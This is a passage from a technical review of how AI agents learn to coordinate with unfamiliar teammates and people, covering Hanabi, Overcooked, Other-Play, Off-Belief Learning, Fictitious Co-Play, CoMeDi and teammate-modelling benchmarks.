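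Self-play has nevertheless produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain why unfamiliar behaviour does less harm in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. An agent in such a game plans for its opponent's best move, so a mistake by the opponent can only help it. In their example, an agent that expected a payoff of 3 gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative version, the agent makes a choice that is worth 8 if its partner also plays the best move, but it gets 1, the worst possible result, if the partner doesn't.

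Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) add in *The Hanabi Challenge* that the equilibria of such competitive two-player games are interchangeable, so a player can learn its part of any equilibrium, whichever one its opponent has learned. This is not true of cooperative games such as the left-right game.

### Hanabi

In Hanabi, a team of two to five players tries to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players can't see their own cards. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A hint uses one of eight shared tokens and identifies all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand. Discarding a card recovers a token. The game ends early if the team makes three wrong plays, and the maximum score is 25.

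A team can give at most 29 hints in a game, which is too few to reveal both the colour and the rank of every card it needs to play. Players therefore depend on conventions about what a hint implies. Even beginners often play a card that a hint has only partly identified, because they assume their partner had a reason to mention it.

Bard and colleagues trained 50 two-player agents separately and selected the ten best. Each scored at least about 20 in self-play. Scores dropped sharply when agents from different runs played together, and some agents scored almost zero with every new partner. A team that made three wrong plays scored zero, so a few misunderstandings could wipe out its whole score. The agents had learned different meanings for the same hints. One used colour hints to tell its partner that the partner's fourth card was probably safe to discard, while another used different colours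 to show which card to play.

A second algorithm, Rainbow, produced almost the same strategy in every run. Its agents mostly gave hints about rank, which typically meant that the partner's newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suggest this happened partly because the agents could remember only one past action, which limited the conventions they could learn. The best Rainbow agent still did badly when paired with agents from the first algorithm, so consistent results from one algorithm don't guarantee coordination with agents from another.

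They also tried to pair their trained agents with SmartBot, a hand-written program built on the assumption that every player follows SmartBot's policy. SmartBot crashed in every game because the trained agents made moves that this assumption ruled out. Simple fixes stopped the crashes, but the teams then scored zero.

A year later, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with a stronger self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 in self-play and only 2.52 in cross-play, even though this experiment gave credit for cards played before a team lost. In one pair, an agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

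However, the size of the drop depended heavily on the training method. When the agents also learned to predict whether cards were playable, the average cross-play score rose to 17.65 and self-play scores hardly changed.

Good cross-play scores don't guarantee good results with people either. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 people from a board game club to play with a self-play agent that averaged 20.99 with agents from other training runs. With people, it averaged 9.15, and 85% of the games ended early because of wrong plays. The participants were not experts, but they did better with an agent trained by a method described in the next section, so inexperience can't explain the whole drop.

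### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks make soup. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for a reward of 20. The cooks have to divide the work and stay out of each other's way. In one of the five kitchens they must move around a narrow ring, and in another neither cook can make and deliver a soup alone.

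The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and split the recordings into two sets. They trained one network on each set to imitate human players. An ego agent practised with one of these networks, and the other stood in for a human partner in the tests. The researchers compared this ego agent with agents trained by self-play or in a population of other learning agents.

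Agents trained through self-play or in a population scored very well with their own kind but much worse with the human stand-in. They struggled to match even a network that imitated people. The ego agent trained with a human model did much better. A human-like partner is less skilled than a trained agent, which would lower any team's score. To see what score was achievable, Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent directly with the stand-in. The self-play agents scored far below that agent, so the stand-in's lower skill explained only part of the drop.

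Sixty people then each played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent that had practised with a human model scored higher than both other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues think the advantage was smaller because people learned to work around the other agents' habits.

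In a kitchen with two pots, for example, the self-play agents used only the top one. If a person started filling the bottom pot, the agent waited for that person to deliver soup from the top one. In the ring, the agents' strategy relied on everyone moving in one direction during each part of the task, so they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

The researchers also tested a planner designed for a partner that follows a nearly optimal joint plan. It did badly with the human stand-in, which moved much more slowly than such a partner would. Giving the planner an exact model of the stand-in improved its score, but with the model learned from the other set of recordings, it got stuck in loops. So a reasonable but imperfect teammate model can help one kind of agent and cause another to fail.

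The simulated results warrant some caution. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared similar imitation networks with recordings of people in three of the kitchens and found that the networks didn't reproduce all the ways people divided the cooking and deliveries.

It is also possible that practising with an imitation network helped mainly because the network behaved more randomly, not because it resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because population training should also make agents robust but did not solve the problem. This is fairly weak evidence, since agents that learn together in a population can develop shared conventions.

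### Teammates with partly different goals

Agents in Hanabi and Overcooked always benefit from cooperating. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* studies teammates whose goals may or may not overlap with the ego agent's. If $\mathcal{G}^{\text{ego}}$ contains the goals that reward the ego agent, $\mathcal{G}^{\text{team}}$ those that reward at least one teammate, and $\mathcal{G}^{\text{solo}}$ those that one agent can achieve alone, the goals worth pursuing are

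$$\mathcal{G}^{*}=\mathcal{G}^{\text{ego}}\cap(\mathcal{G}^{\text{team}}\cup\mathcal{G}^{\text{solo}}).$$

In one test, two agents moved around a grid with a goal in each corner. When they reached a corner together, each agent earned a reward of 1 if that corner was among its own goals and 0 otherwise. The ego agent could instead earn 0.2 by going to the centre alone. It could not leave a goal after reaching it, so it did better to head for a rewarding corner only if the teammate was more than 20% likely to come too. When the two agents had no goals in common, an ego agent trained with ordinary PPO went to the centre less than 30% of the time.

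The paper proposes GRILL, a method that learns how to pursue each goal by imitating recorded agents and learns which goal to choose by reinforcement learning. In a version of level-based foraging with three kinds of fruit, GRILL pursued worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time and earned more reward than PPO, LIAM and another method with a teammate model. However, it still worked alone too often when a teammate could have helped.

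The ego agent also received a noisy signal of its teammate's goals. Adding a LIAM-style teammate model to GRILL raised the average return in the foraging task by 5.5% when the signal was fairly clear, 95.2% when it was very noisy and 142.6% when there was no signal. The model evidently helped most when the ego agent had no easier way to find out its teammate's goals. These tests used only one teammate, in full view.

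### Robot teams that change during a task

The GPL method described earlier can handle teammates that arrive and leave, but it was tested in simulated games. *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studies physical robots that may also have to work in unfamiliar surroundings. A search-and-rescue drone, for example, might lose contact with its squad and have to work with an unfamiliar ground robot.

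The test task was pursuit, in which robots cooperate to catch moving targets. Agents trained in a fixed set of layouts, then faced new arrangements of obstacles and new partners that had been trained with different algorithms and rewards. Pursuers could also join or leave partway through an episode, so a plan that suited the original team might stop working.

Li and colleagues' method, HOLA, gradually increases the variety of partners and environments during training. It represents cooperation with a hypergraph, a network in which one link can connect three or more agents. This matters in pursuit because surrounding a target may take three robots, and scores for pairs would not measure how well all three work together. They report that HOLA did better than two population-based methods, a standard joint-training method, and self-play in tests with new environments, new partners, and changing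 team sizes. The trained policies also worked on real drones and four-legged robots without further training, including with unfamiliar teammates in new environments.

However, working with unfamiliar partners may be easier in pursuit than in Hanabi, because a robot's position and movement reveal much of what it is trying to do, while the meaning of a Hanabi hint can depend entirely on what a pair has learned together.

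## How can an agent be trained for teammates it has never met?

Researchers have tried two strategies. One is to train the agent to avoid arbitrary conventions, which works if the designers of its future teammates do the same. The other is to let it practise with many different partners, which works if its future teammates resemble some of them.

The lever game from the previous section, in which matching earns 1 on nine levers and 0.9 on the tenth, shows that these two assumptions can call for different choices. A stranger that learned by ordinary self-play will pull one of the nine, so the ego agent does best to pull one of them too, which earns 0.11 on average, while the tenth would earn nothing. But a stranger trained to avoid arbitrary choices will pull the tenth, so the ego agent can earn 0.9 by pulling it too. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* uses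 this contrast to distinguish zero-shot coordination from ad hoc teamwork.

### Other-Play

Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes self-play so that agents can't coordinate through arbitrary labels. It uses the symmetries of a task, which are ways of relabelling states, observations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping two of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. Swapping one of them with the tenth is not, because the rewards differ. If $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the teammate's policy after relabelling, training maximises

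$$J_{\mathrm{OP}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\,\big[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\big].$$

If both agents plan to pull the third lever, a random relabelling makes the teammate's choice equally likely to be any of the first nine levers, so their expected reward is 1/9. The tenth lever stays the same under every relabelling, so a pair that plans to pull it gets 0.9. Separately trained agents therefore all learn to pull the tenth lever. Their cross-play reward rises from 0.11 to 0.9, while their self-play reward falls from 1 to 0.9.

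Hanabi's symmetries are the 120 ways of reordering its five colours. In each training game, each agent sees the colours under its own random reordering, so agents can't learn a special meaning for blue hints that doesn't also apply to red ones. The table shows average scores with and without the extra task of predicting whether cards are playable.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
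| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Ordinary self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The 20 people from the board game club averaged 15.75 points with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Wrong plays ended 45% of the games with the Other-Play agent early, compared with 85% of those with the self-play agent. Hu and colleagues used the same 20 decks for both agents, and people scored higher with the Other-Play agent on 15 decks and lower on three.

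Other-Play requires the designer to know the symmetries, and it can't prevent conventions that don't depend on them. Reordering the ranks would change Hanabi's rules, so rank hints can still acquire arbitrary meanings. Colour hints as a group can too. For example, one agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

Several incompatible policies can also score equally well on Other-Play's measure. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* proves this, and suggests that such ties may explain the gap of more than eight points that remained in Hanabi without card prediction. The paper adds a tie-breaking rule, but concedes that agreeing on such a rule is the kind of arbitrary arrangement that zero-shot coordination is meant to avoid.

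### Off-Belief Learning

Conventions work because agents read more into each other's actions than the actions directly reveal. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, control this inference. Their agent interprets all past actions as if a fixed, known policy $\pi_0$ had chosen them, but assumes that everyone will follow the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on. If $\tau^i$ is what agent $i$ has observed and $\tau$ is the full history, the value of an action is

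$$Q(a\mid\tau^i)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P(\tau\mid\tau^i,\pi_0)}\big[\text{return from playing } a \text{ and then following } \pi_1\big],$$

and $\pi_1$ gives higher probability to actions with higher values. The simplest choice of $\pi_0$ is a policy that acts at random. A green hint from a random player still reveals that a card is green, but gives no reason to think that the card is playable.

They illustrate this with a game in which Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog and Bob can't. Alice can signal with a light at no penalty, let Bob see the pet for a penalty of 5, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob can guess, which earns 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or end the game for 0.5. Pairs trained by self-play learn to use the light as a code for the pet and earn 10. But about half of the pairs learn the opposite code from the rest, so agents from different pairs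 average about 0 when they play together.

In Off-Belief Learning, Bob treats the light as random. Guessing would then earn him 0 on average, so he would take the 0.5 instead. Alice anticipates this and shows him the pet, which earns 5: 10 for his correct guess minus 5 for showing it. Agents from separate runs all reached this solution.

Hu and colleagues prove that $\pi_0$, together with a setting for how random $\pi_1$ should be, determines $\pi_1$ uniquely, so in theory separate training runs can't arrive at different conventions. Repeating the procedure with $\pi_1$ in place of $\pi_0$ produces a level-2 agent. This agent assumes that past hints came from a level-1 player, who tends to share useful facts, so it can infer a little more from each hint. Hu and colleagues tested the agents in Hanabi, both in cross-play and with a bot that imitates people's games from an online platform.

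| Agent | Cross-play | With the human-like bot |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level-1 score shows that a pair can earn almost 21 of the 25 points with essentially no conventions.

The uniqueness proof covers only games in which players take turns. If both players move once, at the same time, there are no past actions to reinterpret, and the method is identical to self-play. A designer can avoid this by ordering the moves and hiding the first move from the player who moves second. In the left-right game, a teammate that moves second assumes that the ego agent chose at random, so left is worth 5 and right is worth 3. The teammate goes left, and the ego agent expects this and goes left too. But in other games the chosen order can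 change the result, so the designers would have to agree on the order.

### Does everyone have to use the same learning rule?

The guarantees of both methods hold only if the partner learned by the same method. Other-Play agents in Hanabi tend to rely on rank hints. When Hu and colleagues paired them with an agent that had learned to rely on colour hints, the average score was 4.05. Level-4 Off-Belief Learning scored 21.78 with that partner, but only 14.46 with an Other-Play agent that used rank hints, which is over nine points below its score with agents trained by the same method. The 11 versions that Wolski and colleagues compared in cross-play were all versions of Other-Play, so their result shows only that small differences in code do little harm when all the agents follow the same rule.

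The shared rule may not need to be specialised, however. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary PPO with an unusually large entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices random during training. After training, the agent always takes the action it gives the highest probability. In two-player Hanabi, increasing the bonus's weight from 0.01 to 0.05 hardly changed self-play scores but raised the average cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, slightly above the 24.30 of the paper's own version of Off-Belief Learning.

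They also prove that, with a large enough bonus, an idealised form of this training reaches the same joint policy from every starting point, and that this policy treats symmetrical options alike. The left-right game suggests why. With a large bonus, both agents choose almost at random, so left is worth about 5 to each and right about 3. Both therefore slightly prefer left, and go left once the randomness is removed.

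The method fails when a good outcome depends on a reliable partner. Suppose that showing Bob the pet reduces the reward by 8, so that Alice can earn 2 by showing it or 1 by ending the game. If Bob often acts at random, he may guess wrong even after seeing the pet, so Alice learns to end the game. Forkel and colleagues found a similar problem in Yokai, where a bonus large enough to make agents from separate runs compatible also made them play very badly.

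### MATE: agreeing during play

If both conventions in the left-right game gave a reward of 10, nothing would distinguish them, and an agent trained by Other-Play would average 5 in a single round, whatever it did. To do better, the agents need a way to agree during the interaction. People often do this by noticing what the other person is looking at.

Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give agents a similar ability with a method called MATE. Each agent's network produces an attention map, which records how much weight it gives to each part of the image it sees. MATE sends this map to the partner at the next step, translated into the partner's own labels. An additional loss trains each agent to attend to the objects that its partner is about to attend to:

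$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MATE}}=-\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\sum_{e}q^{j}_t(e)\log p^{i}_t(e).$$

Here $p^i_t(e)$ is the share of agent $i$'s attention on object $e$ at step $t$, and $q^j_t(e)$ is larger the sooner partner $j$ will focus on that object. The episode length is $T$.

In the simplest test, two agents had to pick the same card out of five after seven steps of deliberation, but each saw the cards in a different order and in different colours. Agents trained by self-play, Other-Play or PPO with a large entropy bonus did no better than chance with agents they hadn't trained with. MATE agents succeeded 87% of the time with their training partners and 82% with agents from other runs.

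This comparison favours MATE, because the other agents could not observe what their partners were considering. But access to the partner's attention was not enough on its own. When Benintendi and colleagues removed the additional loss but kept the exchange of maps, success fell back to chance.

In a harder version of Overcooked, where only one cook knows the recipe, MATE scored 132 in cross-play, against 117 for Other-Play and 125 for PPO with a large entropy bonus. Its lead over PPO is within the margin of error. Nobody has yet tested MATE with people. It also requires partners to share their attention in a compatible form, which designers would also have to agree on.

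### Fictitious Co-Play

Practising with a variety of partners requires no agreement with the designers of future teammates. The simplest successful method is Fictitious Co-Play, from Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random seed. They saved each agent before training, when it had reached half its final reward, and at the end. This gave a set $D$ of 96 partners, which they then froze. The ego agent learned a policy that did as well as possible with a random member of the set:

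$$\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{\pi'\in D}J(\pi,\pi').$$

Using different seeds varies the partners' conventions, and using saved versions varies their skill. In Overcooked, the variation in skill mattered a great deal. The table shows the average number of soups delivered with three kinds of new partner.

| Partner | All saved versions | Fully trained partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Network that imitates people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
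| Other self-play agents, at various stages of training | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

An ego agent trained only with experts has never had to do most of the work itself. Varying the partners' network architectures helped only when earlier versions of the partners were left out of training.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* found that imitation networks don't reproduce everything people do, but Strouse and colleagues also tested their agents with 114 people. Fictitious Co-Play agents scored significantly higher with these participants than agents trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a model of human players. The participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agents as partners. In this study, training with varied artificial partners prepared agents for people better than training with a model learned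 from a small amount of human data.

### Partners that need different responses

Training with new random seeds doesn't guarantee new conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives the example of two pairs of cooks who divide the work identically but walk to the onions by different routes. A method that compares action probabilities would count these as different conventions, although a cook from one pair could join the other without reducing the reward. Cross-play reward is a better measure because it falls only if the difference affects cooperation.

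BRDiv, a 2023 method that the *JaxAHT* library includes, trains several teammates at once, each with its own best-response partner. Let $M_{ij}$ be the return when teammate $i$ plays with the partner trained for teammate $j$. In outline, BRDiv maximises

$$\sum_i M_{ii}+\eta\sum_{i\neq j}\big[(M_{ii}-M_{ij})+(M_{ii}-M_{ji})\big].$$

The first sum rewards competence, and the second rewards teammates that need different partners. In the left-right game, a set of two teammates that both go left scores 20, while a set with one that goes left and one that goes right scores $16+32\eta$. Under BRDiv, the varied set therefore scores higher when $\eta$ is above 0.125.

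Sarkar and colleagues' method, CoMeDi, adds conventions one at a time. Given the set $D$ found so far, it looks for a new convention $\pi_n$ that works well with itself but badly with the most compatible member of the set:

$$\max_{\pi_n}\ J(\pi_n,\pi_n)-\alpha\max_{\pi^*\in D}J(\pi_n,\pi^*).$$

If the set already contains the left convention, going left again scores $10-10\alpha$ and going right scores 6, so CoMeDi adds the right convention when $\alpha$ is above 0.4.

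### Partners that sabotage strangers

Rewarding low cross-play scores has a serious side effect, because a partner can get a low score with strangers by ruining the game on purpose. Sarkar and colleagues describe a cook that detects strangers with a signal, which they call a handshake. The cook puts a plate in an odd place and cooks normally if its partner picks it up. Otherwise, it treats the partner as a stranger and stops cooperating.

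A 20-round left-right game shows how the training method can reward sabotage. Suppose the set contains only a partner that always goes left, and $\alpha=1$. A partner that always goes right earns 120 with its own copy and 0 with the existing partner, so it scores 120. A saboteur goes right in the first round as a handshake. If its partner does the same, it goes left from then on, and otherwise it keeps going right. It earns $6+19\times10=196$ with its own copy and 0 with the existing partner, so it scores 196. The saboteur scores higher than the partner with a different convention, even though its main strategy, going left, is already in the set.

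A formula from Sarkar and colleagues helps to explain what has gone wrong. They measure a set of conventions by how well its best member does with each partner that the ego agent might meet. Adding $\pi_n$ improves this measure by at least

$$p(\pi_n)\Big[J(\pi_n,\pi_n)-\max_{\pi^*\in D}J(\pi_n,\pi^*)\Big],$$

where $p(\pi_n)$ is the probability of meeting a partner that follows $\pi_n$. The training objective leaves out this probability. Few real teammates would use the saboteur's handshake, so practising with it is almost worthless however high it scores.

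CoMeDi addresses this with mixed-play. Some training games begin with a stretch of random length in which the actions come from either self-play or cross-play. The game then switches to ordinary self-play without notice, and the agent has to earn as much reward as it can. The saboteur can therefore no longer use a failed handshake to decide whether to cooperate, because it may be about to play the remaining rounds with its own copy and would lose up to 10 in reward each round by refusing.

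Sarkar and colleagues used CoMeDi's conventions to train an agent to play Overcooked, then tested it with people. It scored significantly higher and received better ratings than agents trained by self-play or with partners chosen because their action probabilities differed. The researchers report that it exceeded human-level performance.

### ROTATE: finding the ego agent's weaknesses

BRDiv and CoMeDi build their sets without checking what the ego agent already does well. ROTATE (2025) alternates between the two jobs, as *JaxAHT* describes. It generates competent teammates that the ego agent handles badly, adds them to the population, trains the ego agent on the whole population, and repeats. To find these teammates, it looks for a high cooperative regret:

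$$J(\mathrm{BR}(\pi'),\pi')-J(\pi^{\mathrm{ego}},\pi').$$

Regret is the reward the best possible partner would earn with teammate $\pi'$ minus the reward the ego agent would earn with that teammate. Suppose the ego agent always goes left. With a teammate that goes left or right at random, it earns 5, but no partner could do better, so the regret is zero. With a teammate that always goes right, the regret is 6, so the ego agent still has something to learn. Searching only for low rewards would also find teammates that no partner could work with.

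Regret doesn't remove the incentive for sabotage. The saboteur in the 20-round game gives a regret of 196 with this ego agent, because a partner that knows the handshake would do very well. Regret is also hard to estimate. *JaxAHT* found that training a new agent from scratch often underestimates the best response's return, so a method that relies on such estimates could overlook the teammates that are hardest to learn to work with. No method was consistently best in the same paper's comparison, which gave each method a controlled computing budget.

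### Changing the task instead of the partner

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, produce different partners by penalising them for going near certain states. If $\tilde S$ is a set of blocked states, a partner's reward becomes

$$\tilde R=R-\alpha\sum_{\tilde s\in\tilde S}\frac{1}{\lVert s'-\tilde s\rVert+\epsilon},$$

where $s'$ is the state it has just reached and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose the blocked state in the left-right game is the one in which both agents have gone left. If the penalty there is more than 4, the right convention becomes the better one, and partners learn to use it.

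In State-Blocked Coordination, a single network learns to play many partners, each penalised for different blocked states. The ego agent never sees which states are blocked, and keeps the original reward. It practises equally often with these partners and with copies of itself. Blocking an essential state, such as the place where cooks collect plates, would produce useless partners, so the method gradually blocks such states less often. The partners train only with copies of themselves and gain nothing when an unfamiliar teammate fails, so they have no incentive to learn to sabotage others.

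In the cross-environment training used by Jha and colleagues (2025), an agent practises only with a copy of itself, but in a great many kitchens. A habit such as always using the top pot fails when the next kitchen has its pots elsewhere, so training favours more general ways of cooperating. A convention that works in every kitchen, such as always passing on the left, could still persist.

Kang and colleagues compared these methods in Overcooked. The table shows average cross-play scores.

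| Kitchen | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | Cross-environment training | State-Blocked Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |

Cross-environment training beat self-play in every kitchen, but it used 3 billion training steps, compared with 30 million for State-Blocked Coordination. An agent trained for many kitchens may well do worse in a particular one than an agent trained only there.

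The largest gap came in a task where four agents had to go to four different places, which they could divide among themselves in 24 ways. State-Blocked Coordination scored 957 in cross-play, and the next best method, Fictitious Co-Play, scored 236. Both scored over 980 in self-play.

These cross-play tests pair agents trained by the same method, so part of the advantage may come from agents in separate runs learning similar habits. Kang and colleagues also tuned their own method for each environment but used the published implementations of the others. The results with people are therefore important. Forty participants played Overcooked with the agents without knowing how each had been trained. State-Blocked Coordination scored highest in all five kitchens and had the fewest collisions per delivery, and participants rated it highest for smooth cooperation.

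### How the training population limits a teammate model

A teammate model can learn only the distinctions that are useful with its training partners. Suppose an ego agent has practised the left-right game only with partners that always go left or always go right. It then meets the copying teammate from earlier sections, which starts by going right. The model classifies this teammate as a partner that always goes right, and both agents keep going right. Every prediction is correct, so the agent can't tell from its prediction error that the pair could get a higher reward.

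Adding a few copiers to the population may not help. As calculated earlier, testing for a copier with 20 rounds left is worthwhile only if the probability of one is above about 15%. The policy with the highest average reward therefore never runs the test if copiers make up 10% of the training partners that start by going right, but always runs it if they make up 20%. This is true even if the encoder, the network and the list of partners stay the same.

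Training with too many copiers can also reduce reward. An ego agent trained with 20% copiers will run the test on every new teammate that starts by going right. If its real teammates never copy, each test loses 12 in reward and reveals nothing useful. Fictitious Co-Play, BRDiv and CoMeDi control which partners are in the population, but none of them can determine from the task alone how common each kind will be among the teammates the ego agent meets.

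## Does modelling teammates improve performance?

Papers that introduce a teammate model usually report that agents do worse without it. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) found that a modelling module helped agents in the combat game StarCraft II work with kinds of teammate they had not trained with. In *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), an agent shared household routines with a human. The routines took more steps and time when the agent couldn't predict the human's actions, probably because it sometimes set out to do a job the human was already doing.

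Such results come from people testing their own methods, though, and a baseline may do worse only because it was tuned less. If the baseline also lacks memory, the comparison can't separate the benefit of modelling a teammate from the benefit of remembering what the teammate did.

### A controlled comparison

*JaxAHT* (September 2026) avoids both problems. It compares plain PPO with LIAM and MeLIBA, which give PPO a learned summary of the teammate. All three agents use the same recurrent network, so plain PPO has memory too. The tasks are level-based foraging on a small and a large grid, two Overcooked kitchens (the cramped room and the ring), and Mini Hanabi, which has three colours and three ranks instead of five of each.

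For each method and task, the researchers tried up to 140 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the one that did best with a set of validation teammates. They then trained each method five times for 30 million steps, or 60 million in the ring, where agents learn more slowly. The training partners came from either Fictitious Co-Play or CoMeDi. The final test used a third set of teammates: hand-written programs, agents trained by several algorithms and, in foraging and Overcooked, policies learned from human play.

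Until recently, few university groups could run such a study. One training run of LIAM took 40 minutes with the older software, while 300 runs took 126 minutes on a single graphics processor with the new library. Tuning mattered because results varied widely with the settings.

Some teammates make much higher rewards possible than others. The study therefore divides the ego agent's return with each teammate by the return of the best response to that teammate, and averages over the set $\mathcal{T}$ of test teammates:

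$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{\pi'\in\mathcal{T}}\frac{J(\pi^{\mathrm{ego}},\pi')}{J(\mathrm{BR}(\pi'),\pi')}.$$

Suppose the left-right game has two test teammates, one that always goes left and one that always goes right. An ego agent that always goes left gets an average return of 5, and one that always goes right gets 3. But both have a normalised return of 0.5, because each gets the maximum return with one teammate and nothing with the other. Normalising gives the two teammates equal weight, even though the maximum return is lower with the one that goes right.

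In foraging, PPO, LIAM and MeLIBA did about equally well on both grids. In Mini Hanabi, LIAM and MeLIBA did markedly worse than PPO. In Overcooked, MeLIBA did substantially better than PPO and LIAM, whichever partners it had trained with, and LIAM also beat PPO in the cramped room.

*JaxAHT* attributes the difference to roles. In these kitchens, somebody has to bring onions and somebody has to deliver soup, so the best response to a partner that only carries onions is very different from the best response to one that only handles plates. A policy may struggle to represent both without a separate summary of the teammate. In the other tasks, recurrent PPO may learn what it needs to know about teammates without the prediction loss, which would then add no information and might interfere with learning to earn reward.

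This is a hypothesis, and the study did not test it by varying the roles within one task. It also fits Hanabi poorly, because the best response there varies with the teammate too. Partners give hints different meanings, and the study's cross-play results show that most of its Hanabi teammates need different responses. Interference between the two objectives is not an obvious explanation either, since the original designs of LIAM and MeLIBA prevent reward from changing the encoder's weights, so the objectives don't compete over them.

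Another possibility is that a game of Mini Hanabi is too short for a model to help. Even a two-player game of full Hanabi lasts only about 65 turns, whereas an Overcooked episode often lasts 400 steps. But a short game wouldn't explain why the model made performance worse.

### Ranking the training partners

The same study compared ways of generating training partners, with total budgets of 195 or 390 million steps. ROTATE, Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi did best overall, and each came first in at least one task. COLE, a 2023 method that focuses training on the partners its agents work with worst, was often the weakest.

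Fictitious Co-Play's result is surprising because researchers developed several later methods to overcome the lack of variety in its partners. *JaxAHT* suggests that earlier comparisons may have controlled computing budgets less carefully. The choice of test teammates could also have helped some methods. Some of these teammates came from CoMeDi, and others from ordinary joint training, which is how Fictitious Co-Play makes its partners. ROTATE had no such advantage. BRDiv wasn't among the best three even though some of the test teammates were its own.

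The best responses used for normalising were hard to find. For most teammates, the researchers trained a PPO agent with that teammate alone for 10 million steps, then took the highest return that any of these PPO agents earned with the teammate. Some ego agents in the benchmark earned a higher return without having trained with that teammate. They had trained with many partners, which may have taught them skills that are hard to learn from one difficult partner.

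The researchers raised their estimates to match, but the true best responses could still be better. If the highest possible return is 10 and the estimate is 8, an agent that earns 8 looks perfect. All methods share the same estimates, so an underestimate doesn't directly favour any of them, but it gives too much weight to the teammates whose best responses are hardest to learn.

### Models that emerge from reward alone

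If recurrent PPO learns about its teammates without a modelling component, its memory should contain information about them. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) looked for this information in agents they had trained to play Overcooked with PPO, using only reward.

The partners could prepare ingredients and serve soup, but at different speeds. A fast partner might act at every step and a slow one only every nine steps. The ego agent had an extra action that decided which job the partner did. To do well, it had to find out which job each partner was faster at.

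Mon-Williams and colleagues compared this agent with one that had no memory and one that had trained with a single partner. The agent earned more reward than either in tests with new partners in five kitchens. It was also better at giving partners the job they were faster at.

They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a partner's speed from the network's internal vector. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Their accuracy rose as the agent gained experience with its partner. It was lowest for an agent that had trained with the full range of partners but couldn't assign their jobs, lower even than for the agent trained with a single partner.

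A probe can detect information that the policy never uses. The single-partner agent had no reason to learn how partners differ, yet a probe could partly recover their speeds, perhaps because a slow partner leaves the kitchen in a different state. The match between the partners' speeds and the jobs they received is better evidence of a working model, because it concerns behaviour.

Another experiment changed the partner halfway through a 600-step episode, from one that prepared ingredients quickly and served slowly to one with the opposite strengths. The ego agent had trained with such changes, but at unpredictable times. In all three kitchens tested, soup production recovered after the change, and the agent switched the partner mostly from preparing to serving.

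The researchers also trained "blind" agents that could perceive only their own position, the direction they faced and what they were holding. Their partners only prepared ingredients, with different amounts of random behaviour. The blind agents delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a blind agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for one without memory. Since the partners had only one job, agents can evidently learn to adapt without assigning tasks to their partners.

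When Mon-Williams and colleagues made the ego agent faster, it learned a policy that ignored the differences between partners. This supports a broader version of the role hypothesis, because the network learned about its partners when that knowledge affected what it should do. But they analysed only the best of five training runs for each kitchen, so it is unclear how reliably models of partners emerge. They also didn't test whether an explicit model would have helped further.

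### Coordination or unfamiliar states?

Agents can fail with new partners because their conventions are incompatible or, as described earlier, because they face unfamiliar situations. Broader training can fix the second problem without any model of the partner. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a benchmark can fail to separate these two causes.

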